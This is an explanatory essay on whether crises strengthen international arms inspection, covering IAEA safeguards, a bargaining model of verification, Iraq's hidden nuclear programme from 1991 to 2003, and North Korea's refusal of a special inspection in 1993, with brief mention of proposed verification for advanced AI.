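# How crises prompt stronger international inspection and verification

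## What inspectors may see, and why states limit it

In an international inspection, officials enter a country to check whether its government is keeping a weapons agreement. Inspection is part of verification, which also includes remote monitoring and the analysis of reports and samples. Nuclear, chemical and missile treaties have relied on inspectors, and some writers now propose similar checks on the development of advanced AI.

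Inspectors have sometimes gained new powers after a crisis, meaning here a discovery, attack, accident or confrontation that exposes a gap in existing rules or checks. After Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991, for example, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that widens inspectors' access. Other crises led to no new powers, and after some of them inspectors lost access they already had. Whether crises reliably strengthen inspection, and whether anyone could count on one to do so for AI, depends largely on what inspectors may see in ordinary times and why even honest governments want to limit it.

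### How an inspection regime works

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. Its safeguards are its system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each makes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

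Inspection starts with a declaration in which the state lists its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. The state also keeps running accounts, which inspectors compare with what they can count, weigh and sample. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should now hold 550. If a stocktaking shows 547, three kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have taken them, or the scales may simply be imperfect. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the usual test, in which analysts treat a gap as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is two kilograms, the missing three would not count as significant. For comparison, eight kilograms of plutonium is the amount at which the agency no longer rules out that someone could make a bomb.

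Inspectors treat a larger gap, a broken seal or a record that contradicts a report as an anomaly and ask the state to explain it. If the state cannot or will not do so, the next steps follow the agency's founding statute, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) describe in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors (the body of member states that oversees safeguards). If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and informs the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or order military action.

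Inspectors report findings, and governments judge them. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act without evidence of a bomb or a theft if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". But the Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration may contain something false or leave something out. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history of the Additional Protocol prepared for the US Department of Energy, uses the field's usual terms for this. A declaration is correct if everything on it is accounted for, and complete if the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

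The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 give the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to *all* nuclear material in peaceful use in the state, whether or not the state has reported it. But the detailed procedures in the second half of the document make material accountancy the central method, with seals and cameras in support, and the technical conclusion is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area. This method is good at detecting theft from a known stock, but material that was never recorded leaves no discrepancy to detect.

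One reason this did not worry people more is that, according to a Belfer Center paper on the state of safeguards, the IAEA believed before 1991 that any secret programme would have links to the declared one, so checks on declared plants would reveal it. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect there was also a tacit assumption that national intelligence services would spot a cheat and pass the location to the agency. These beliefs were not foolish, but they left the search for undeclared activity to luck or to somebody else.

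### What the agreement allowed before 1991

In a routine inspection, which is scheduled, inspectors check that reports match records and that the declared material is where the state says it is. On these visits they had access to the accounting records and otherwise "only to the strategic points" that the agency and the state had agreed on beforehand. A strategic point is a place, such as a storage pond or a loading bay, where an inspector can measure or monitor the flow of material.

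The IAEA model text also requires the agency to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum necessary. A site with very little material gets at most one a year, and a reactor at most a sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days. The agency gives 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, naming the inspectors and the places they will visit. It may make some routine visits unannounced, though it should tell the state in general terms when to expect them. A state may reject individual inspectors and send its own officials with those it accepts.

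Safeguards also did not apply to mining and ore processing, and states had no duty to report trade in nuclear equipment, as opposed to nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that, under the standard arrangements in use until 1992, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it. A government could therefore nearly finish a secret enrichment plant without violating its agreement.

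Special inspections were meant for cases that routine work could not settle. They go beyond the routine number of visits, the agreed places, or both. The agency may seek one when it considers the information it has "not adequate" for its task. The procedure is deliberately slow. The agency and the state consult, and inspectors get the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, and if the matter is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. Officials came to see a special inspection request as an accusation that a Director General could make only with a compelling case. Before its dispute with North Korea in 1993, the agency had carried out only one special inspection, at the invitation of Romania's new government, which wanted its predecessor's activities cleared up.

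### A reactor with a workshop next door

A hypothetical site illustrates the limits. A state runs a declared research centre with a small reactor. In an undeclared workshop two hundred metres away, chemists separate plutonium from uranium that the staff irradiated in secret.

An inspector arrives at the reactor after giving a week's notice. She reads the fuel records, counts the fuel assemblies in the core and the storage pond, checks the seals and collects the camera footage. She may find signs that somebody put extra uranium into the core, but only if the staff have been careless; otherwise everything matches. On her way back to the car she passes the workshop. She has no routine right to go in and can't take her instruments there, because it is neither an agreed strategic point nor part of a declared facility.

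The state is breaking its agreement, since it had to report the uranium and the plutonium. But if engineers in the workshop instead built and spun empty centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with no nuclear material present, the pre-1991 rules required the state to report little or nothing. The state also did not have to report an enrichment plant under construction until the last six months. In all these cases, inspectors could get in only through a special inspection, which the agency had to justify with evidence about a building they could not enter. Iraq turned out to have a site much like this.

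Later arms control agreements added challenge inspections and managed access, which both bear on the workshop. A party to a treaty can demand a challenge inspection at another party's site that it suspects, so the accusation comes from a rival government rather than an agency's staff. Managed access is a set of rules for letting inspectors in while hiding what they don't need to see. The IAEA glossary explains that under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for such arrangements to protect information such as commercial secrets or details that would help others build weapons, but the arrangements must still allow inspectors to establish credibly that nothing undeclared is there. The workshop's staff might, for example, cover a control panel while an inspector takes swipes from the floor. INFCIRC/153 already included a limited version of this idea, which let a state show the agency sensitive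 design drawings on the state's own premises without handing over copies.

Satellites can photograph a workshop without anyone's permission. The images can reveal its location, when it was built and whether lorries are coming and going, and an agency can use them with other intelligence to decide where to look. They rarely show what is happening indoors. Inspectors have to "get under the roof", in the Belfer Center paper's phrase, to find that out.

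### Why an honest state might refuse

States that intend to comply with an agreement may also object to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the best-known argument for this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals don't agree to stop arming, which is very expensive, and share the savings. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but enough inspection would remove that fear. They argue that states don't accept enough inspection because the access that proves compliance also exposes other things, such as the layout of a base, the weakness of a garrison, or the habits of a ruler's bodyguard. A rival may use that knowledge in a war.

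In their model one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The watching state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it on discovering a breach. Secret arming does not pay so long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt before it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. S is the joint saving from a deal, and so the largest reward on offer. W is what the arming state can expect from conflict once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if the other side detects the attempt and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward times the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

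As a made-up example, if we ignore δ and set λ to 0.1, S to 10, W − V to 60 and k to 0.5, the temptation is 5.5. The inequality then holds only if τ is at least 0.5, meaning that monitoring has to catch at least half of all unfinished attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Above it, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the bargain. The inspected state foresees this and refuses inspection. A deal with inspectors is possible if the minimum is below the maximum. If the minimum is higher, both sides may prefer no agreement to any agreement they could check.

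How much inspectors see beyond what they need to check depends on what the treaty limits and where. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Warheads can be assembled quickly in a small space on any number of military bases, so checking for assembly means opening all of them. Secretive states lose more from the same inspection, because a visitor has more to learn. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI and warns that each increase in assurance about a rival's training runs may expose something of strategic value.

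The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two superpowers signed the treaty after negotiators designed narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

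Iraq in the 1990s is the most important case for interpreting a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors long after his weapons programmes had stopped because he was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him and had reportedly placed spies among the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The argument about motive is persuasive, and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support it. Coe and Vaynman also claim that inspections would have prevented the 2003 war if Saddam had not faced this trade-off between proving he had disarmed and protecting himself. That claim assumes that Washington wanted regime change only as a means to disarmament.

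The theory also omits commercial interests, because it treats disclosing information as harmful only when an enemy could use it in a conflict. INFCIRC/153 contains many protections for industry. It requires inspectors to guard commercial secrets, avoid hampering economic development and ask for the minimum of data. States with no military secrets at stake still had reasons of money and convenience to restrict inspectors.

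### What a crisis could change

Coe and Vaynman do not treat crises as a cause of agreements, but their model suggests that a crisis can raise the value that other states place on assurance. This could lead to more intrusive inspection or make a deal unworkable. Suppose a discovery shows that secret arming succeeds more often than anyone thought, and λ in the example above rises from 0.1 to 0.12. If nothing else changes, the temptation rises to 6.7 and monitoring must catch 62.5 per cent of unfinished attempts instead of half. If the ceiling is 70 per cent, the two states can still reach a deal, with more intrusive inspection than before. If it is 60 per cent, no deal is workable, including the one they had.

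A crisis can also make staying outside an agreement worse for a state, through sanctions, isolation or the loss of nuclear trade. In the model, this raises the ceiling on how much inspection the state will accept, because it has less to gain from staying closed. Threats of force also make refusal worse, but they make whatever inspectors might learn more dangerous to the state that lets them in.

A crisis may also change neither. Outrage does not change the calculation if governments already assumed the worst, or if the state in question is too powerful to punish. Public attention may also fade before negotiators have a text, a timing problem that theories of policy windows address.

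The law is also an obstacle, because any amendment to a safeguards agreement under the IAEA model needs the consent of both the agency and the state. Catching one government in a lie therefore gives inspectors no new rights in other countries. A state that has just lost a war may have to accept whatever the victors impose, but all the others could refuse. Most of them had broken no rule, and wider access meant more visitors, more paperwork and more exposure because another state had cheated.

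## Iraq, 1991: a weapons programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former inspector who led one of the teams sent there after the Gulf War. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium, separating plutonium and developing a component for a bomb. The inspectors found this out only because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, lost the war that followed and had to accept ceasefire terms.

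### Resolutions 687 and 707

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one, set those terms. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose measures on states without their consent. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and every related component, factory and research site. It had to hand the material to the IAEA for removal and accept the destruction or disabling of the rest. Inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others chosen by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a new body that also dealt with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The formal ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance, which came on 6 April. The embargo on Iraqi exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

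After four months of obstruction, the Council unanimously adopted the stronger *Resolution 707* (1991) on 15 August. It demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, equipment, record or vehicle that inspectors wished to see, and it allowed them to fly over the whole country. Iraq had to stop moving or destroying equipment, answer every question, and halt all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

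These powers applied only to Iraq and went far beyond ordinary safeguards. A UN body chose the sites, inspectors could take away documents and blow up buildings, and a refusal put the ceasefire at risk. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, describes the operation as "quasi-military" in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

### What the inspectors found, and how

On 18 April Iraq declared that it had nothing to report under the resolution's nuclear terms. It also falsely denied having a biological weapons programme. On 27 April, after the IAEA asked for clarification, Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, a uranium ore plant at Al Qaim and the nuclear material it had already reported under safeguards. This list left out the large enrichment plants and the two main weapons sites, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American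 Scientists.

The first inspection team, 35 people, arrived on 14 May. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and Iraqi staff had stripped the buildings, burnt records and, in one area, scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. They willingly showed inspectors the reactor fuel, which they had buried in pits on farmland during the war. The team also visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where at least one government suspected that Iraq was enriching uranium in centrifuges. The inspectors saw no centrifuges. Iraq said the site made transformers, but inspectors noticed that its rows of identical distribution cabinets had supplied far more electricity than a transformer factory would need.

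Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be magnets. At about the same time, reports surfaced that Iraq was using electromagnetic isotope separation. This method sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used the method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it. Experts from that wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs from Tarmiya, and the site's purpose became much clearer.

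Laboratory measurements of isotopes in dust that inspectors had wiped from surfaces at the sites supported the same conclusion. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), analysts found uranium with other proportions of uranium-235 that matched no declared material, including some with so little that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it.

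The second team arrived on 22 June to look for the magnets. Guards kept it out of a military camp at Abu Ghraib for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, at Falluja. While guards argued with them at the gate, two members of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment, some of it uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

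On 7 July, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported and some recovered during phosphate fertiliser production. In the covering letter, which Britain's later Iraq Inquiry summarises, Iraq called this a "peaceful nuclear programme" and blamed the secrecy on the failure of international guarantees to protect its facilities from attack. (Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.) On 18 July the IAEA Board found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, the first such report on any state.

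Iraq's 7 July declaration also mentioned laboratory work on plutonium, and the fourth team learned the details at the end of the month. Scientists had secretly made fuel, irradiated it in the IRT-5000 reactor and separated plutonium from it. They obtained only five or six grams, but they had used a reactor that inspectors had been visiting. A follow-up report to the Board, which the agency lists in *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), concerned this misuse of safeguarded facilities.

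Iraq still denied any work on the bomb itself. In September the sixth team, acting on intelligence, went to two buildings in central Baghdad where the Iraqis had left many documents. On 23 September officials took most of the papers back by force, kept them for about six hours and removed the weapons group's reports. From 24 September they held the inspectors in a car park because the team would not give up other documents, and television broadcast the scene around the world. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the stand-off lasted four days, and Iraq let the team leave with the papers after the Council's president issued a statement threatening enforcement action.

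One document was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a core of nuclear material. It described work on the firing system, the implosion calculations and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. Other papers proved that Al Atheer, supposedly a centre for materials science, was a site for developing and producing nuclear weapons. Iraq acknowledged weapons research on 14 October 1991. A week later it admitted it had built Al Atheer partly to serve the weapons programme.

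### How close Iraq was to a bomb

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) puts the cost of the enrichment effort, which covered at least five methods, at more than $1 billion. The plant at Tarmiya was to have 90 electromagnetic separators and produce about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq was also building a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, using only Iraqi contractors. For centrifuges, it had imported designs, parts and German expertise.

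Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme produced little. By January 1991 engineers had installed eight of the separators at Tarmiya, and in their best month these ran at about 5 per cent of their design output. The whole programme yielded about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. Albright, who took part in the inspections and used the seized progress reports, thought Iraq was highly unlikely to have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium before 1992 or 1993, and would probably have needed at least another year or two. Inspectors had made higher estimates early on because they assumed that the machines worked as designed.

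### Why the IAEA had missed it

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the safeguards system itself. Inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine right to enter the undeclared buildings next door, and much of the programme broke no reporting rule. Iraq produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim without having to report it, because the material had not reached the stage at which full safeguards began. It could also make magnet poles and test centrifuge rotors without reporting it, since neither activity involved nuclear material. Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and a centrifuge factory at Al Furat were unfinished, so Iraq had no firm duty to report them yet. But Tarmiya and Al Jesira, a plant that prepared uranium for the separators, already contained nuclear material, so hiding them was a clear violation.

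In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and blocking Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment, but they gave the IAEA no evidence it could act on. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have been enough, because purchase records did not show where the equipment had gone. Even if a government had named Tarmiya in 1990, the Director General would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

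The agency was partly responsible for the failure. It had never used its power to demand special inspections, and it rarely used its continuing right to recheck the design of declared plants. It did not review published information systematically and was reluctant to accept information from outsiders. It had also never taken swipe samples, although its existing agreements in principle allowed them where inspectors already had access. The plutonium is the most embarrassing example, because the material was irradiated in a reactor under safeguards.

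The division of blame affected the remedy. At the Board's meetings in February 1992, India and Pakistan argued that the existing rules were adequate and that the agency had failed to apply them in states with comprehensive agreements. Neither country had joined the treaty, and both wanted to keep their own, more limited safeguards unchanged. Their argument has some force for the plutonium and perhaps for Tarmiya, but applying the old rules better would not have obliged Iraq to disclose a half-built enrichment plant.

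### The first repairs

The agency started with changes that its existing agreements already allowed. Hans Blix, the Director General, put two proposals to the Board in November 1991, one on special inspections and one on reporting new plants.

On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections and to obtain additional information and access to additional locations. It added that it expected such inspections to "only occur on rare occasions". Few members objected, partly because Blix's staff had consulted them beforehand, but they disagreed about what evidence could justify an inspection. Blix wanted to use information from governments, including intelligence, and the Board left this out of its decision. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission. The German representative maintained that the Director General could use all available information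 "regardless of its source", after assessing it critically, and France thought the decision could be read that way.

Governments worried more about reporting designs early. States were now to inform the agency as soon as they decided to build or modify a plant, provide preliminary designs and then further details in stages, and complete the design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. Previously they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Germany, Canada and Egypt, among others, said it would be hard to tell what was relevant so early. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign designers might have to give their consent, and India and Zaire thought the early information trivial and expensive to collect. The change applied to states with comprehensive agreements, which did not include the five recognised nuclear powers. Four of the five endorsed it, and China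 made no comment.

The Board approved the rule in February 1992, but it could only "call upon" states to follow it, and each state had to adapt its own arrangements with the agency. A government set on cheating could still leave a building site unreported, but this became easier to punish because, under the new rule, the unreported site would be evidence of a breach. In 1989, a photograph of Ash Sharqat under construction would not have proved that Iraq had breached its agreement.

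At the same meetings the Board discussed a more ambitious plan for states to report their trade in nuclear equipment and for inspectors to check it. Most members accepted some reporting, but many thought the checks costly or impractical, and the Board postponed them. Blix asked what governments would accept in return for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small. The agency took up the larger question of new legal rights in 1993, in a review called Programme 93+2, which led to the Additional Protocol in 1997.

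### What even coercive inspection missed

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the ministry in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes. After he defected in August 1995, Iraq handed the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of maraging steel (a very strong alloy used in centrifuges) and enough carbon fibre for over a thousand centrifuges.

In August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to take highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards and turn it into a bomb within six months. According to Albright, the project was several months behind schedule when Gulf War bombing stopped it in January 1991. Nuclear material accountancy was designed to detect this kind of diversion of declared material. Inspectors would presumably have found the fuel missing on their next visit, but they came only about every six months.

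Inspectors had missed all this despite four years in Iraq with almost unlimited legal powers. Iraq's own tally, in the National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), lists 573 nuclear inspections by 34 teams between May 1991 and July 1997. But the right to enter any building is of limited use to inspectors who do not know which one to search, and papers and steel are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

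But the agency had found and destroyed most of what Iraq would have needed to make a bomb. By November 1992 it had completed most of this work, which eventually included demolishing more than 50,000 square metres of floor space. It identified relatively little banned equipment after that, and Iraq surrendered most of this equipment after Kamel left. Coercive inspection had therefore worked better against factories than against documents and stored materials. Iraq claimed that Kamel had acted without the government's knowledge. The agency considered the continued hiding of documents and equipment inconsistent with Iraq's claim to have abandoned the programme in April 1991.

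### The weapons that were not there

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In its reports that year, the IAEA found no indication that Iraq could still produce weapons-usable material in any practical quantity. It also warned, reasonably for a search of a whole country, that finding "no indication" of banned items did not prove that none existed. It considered it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components.

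Suspicion grew over the next four years. In September 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote in the foreword to the UK Government's *Iraq's Weapons Of Mass Destruction* that Saddam had continued his weapons programme since the inspectors left. The Security Council sent inspectors back that November. By late January 2003 the IAEA had carried out 139 inspections at 106 locations, including places that other governments had named, and had found no banned nuclear activity. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, reported to the Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that there was no sign Iraq had revived its "defunct" nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their search teams afterwards found no revived nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

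Kelley goes further than ElBaradei did at the time and writes that the agency had by then thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. But governments could interpret the same clean inspections very differently, depending on what they believed beforehand. If p is the probability that a programme exists and d is the chance that inspectors would find it, then after they find nothing the probability falls to

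p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that inspectors would find an existing weapons programme 80 per cent of the time. If they search and find nothing, a government that thought a programme was 50 per cent likely should lower its estimate to about 17 per cent. A government that started at 90 per cent should lower its estimate only to about 64 per cent, or to about 84 per cent if it thinks inspectors would find a programme only 40 per cent of the time.

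Iraq's record of lying made many officials think a hidden programme was more likely, and Kamel's defection gave them a reason to doubt that inspectors would find one. That helps explain the mistake but does not excuse it. By 2003 the inspectors had far better records and instruments than in 1991, and Iraq was cooperating extensively. They had also visited sites chosen by the governments that suspected Iraq, so finding nothing was evidence against both the intelligence and the existence of a programme. Tips from governments had led inspectors to the magnets and the weapons documents in 1991, but similar tips led to nothing in 2003. The governments that went to war still trusted their intelligence over the inspections.

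## North Korea, 1992–1994: a special inspection refused

The IAEA Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections in February 1992, and a year later the agency tried to use that right in North Korea against the government's will. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. By then it had run a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, for six years without inspectors. The reactor used natural uranium fuel in a graphite core, a design well suited to producing plutonium for weapons.

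North Korea's first declaration, on 4 May 1992, listed a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, built for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to the declaration, the plant had run once, in 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods. The run yielded about 90 grams of plutonium (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*), roughly 1 per cent of the eight kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. North Korea seemed open at first. It showed Hans Blix around the plant that May and invited agency officials to visit any site in the country, declared or not.

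### How the samples contradicted the declaration

While uranium fuel sits in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium-239. Some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium and leaves highly radioactive waste that contains traces of it. Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes what laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States found.

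One test dated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.4 years, the value given in *Seaborg's Plutonium?* (2014), a study of a historic plutonium sample. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from about zero. If we ignore the much slower decay of americium itself, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom after t years is

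2^(t/14.4) − 1

This works out at about 5 americium atoms per 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the dust in the glove boxes should have had a ratio close to 10 per 100 by mid-1992. Dust from 1991 would have a ratio close to 5 per 100, and dust from 1989 close to 16. The agency's measurements pointed to three separation campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

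Analysts need several samples, because an even mixture of dust from 1989 and 1991 would look much like dust from 1990. The dating can be quite precise. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) reports a trial on reference samples that chemists had separated in 1970. After about fifty years, the calculated separation date was off by 22 days for one sample and 184 days for another.

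Another test compared the declared plutonium with the waste. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plutonium separated from fuel should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium left in the waste. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is between 0.03 and 0.06 in weapon-grade plutonium and reaches 0.4 in plutonium from power reactors, according to *Isolation of Pu-isotopes from environmental samples using ion chromatography* (2025). If, hypothetically, the declared plutonium had a ratio of 0.03 and the plutonium in the waste 0.04, they could not both have come from one uniform batch of fuel. The agency found a mismatch of this kind. It also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

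In a briefing to the Security Council in April 1993, Blix said the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like "two gloves which don't match", and that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993). He meant that North Korea probably had plutonium and waste that it had not shown to inspectors.

But inspectors could not tell from isotope ratios whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The extra fuel would have yielded a few tens of grams at most if it had come from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it might have yielded several kilograms if it had come from the Yongbyon reactor. That reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to replace much of its fuel. Christensen and colleagues estimated that a full core contained 8.8 kilograms of plutonium at that time.

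North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements. The evidence for more than one reprocessing campaign was strong, but the evidence for a bomb's worth of plutonium was circumstantial, and only more samples could show whether North Korea had that much.

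### Two suspected waste sites

Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 90 grams would leave 18 cubic metres and 8.8 kilograms would leave 1,760. A government could hide the plutonium almost anywhere but would need a purpose-built store for the waste.

American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. One was a 50-metre-long building just east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys and two trenches leading from the laboratory, perhaps for pipes. In later pictures, banked-up earth hid the lower storey. The other was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied reactors, including the one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. North Korea had covered it with soil, removed the road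 and planted trees and shrubs.

Inspectors had already visited the building in September 1992, after taking up North Korea's invitation and asking to see it. Albright (2000) recounts in *Presentations by David Albright* that their hosts first took them to a coal plant and relented after the weekend. The inspectors had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint. They saw one storey containing military equipment and no sign of a basement.

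### The request and the refusal

Blix at first avoided asking for a special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. At a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992, he instead asked to visit both sites under North Korea's standing invitation, which he thought would be less dramatic. The North Korean minister did not refuse outright, but permission never came. A senior delegation went to Pyongyang in January, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks there discussing the discrepancies, but neither got access to the sites.

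On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection to obtain operating records and samples from both sites. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the argument that followed. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of information from another country. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not then ignore photographs of possible waste stores. Military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, but the agency was willing to discuss ways to protect military secrets if inspectors could still take samples.

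The Board discussed the case in closed session later that month, and the agency's staff showed members the satellite pictures. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the members as "stunned to silence". The Board now accepted in practice the use of intelligence from governments, which its 1992 decision had left out. On 25 February it adopted a resolution without a vote, declaring access to both sites "essential and urgent" and giving Blix one month to report back. This was the first time the Board had used its power to demand a special inspection without delay.

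On 10 March North Korea refused to admit inspectors, citing the American and South Korean military exercise Team Spirit and its own "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger. Its statement accused the United States of rehearsing a nuclear war and the agency's staff of siding with the Americans.

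On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Board based this finding on the country's refusal of access, which left the agency unable to verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

North Korea may have had more than one reason to refuse. The buried basement and the planted trees suggest that it was hiding evidence of reprocessing. It was also technically still at war with the United States, which had used satellites to identify the sites, and it told the agency that the visits would set a precedent for inspecting military bases. Albright recalls that North Korean officials went from almost friendly to almost hostile toward inspectors when Team Spirit resumed. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that a state fears inspection more when an enemy could use what inspectors learn.

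### A right to ask and the means to compel

The agency had a legal right to ask for access, and the Board could declare the request urgent, but neither could make North Korea open the two sites. Blix told the Security Council that it had to back the agency's rights when a state resisted them. The Council had done so in Iraq, which had just lost a war, by imposing an embargo and threatening renewed war. It called on North Korea to meet its obligations, but inspectors still did not get into the sites.

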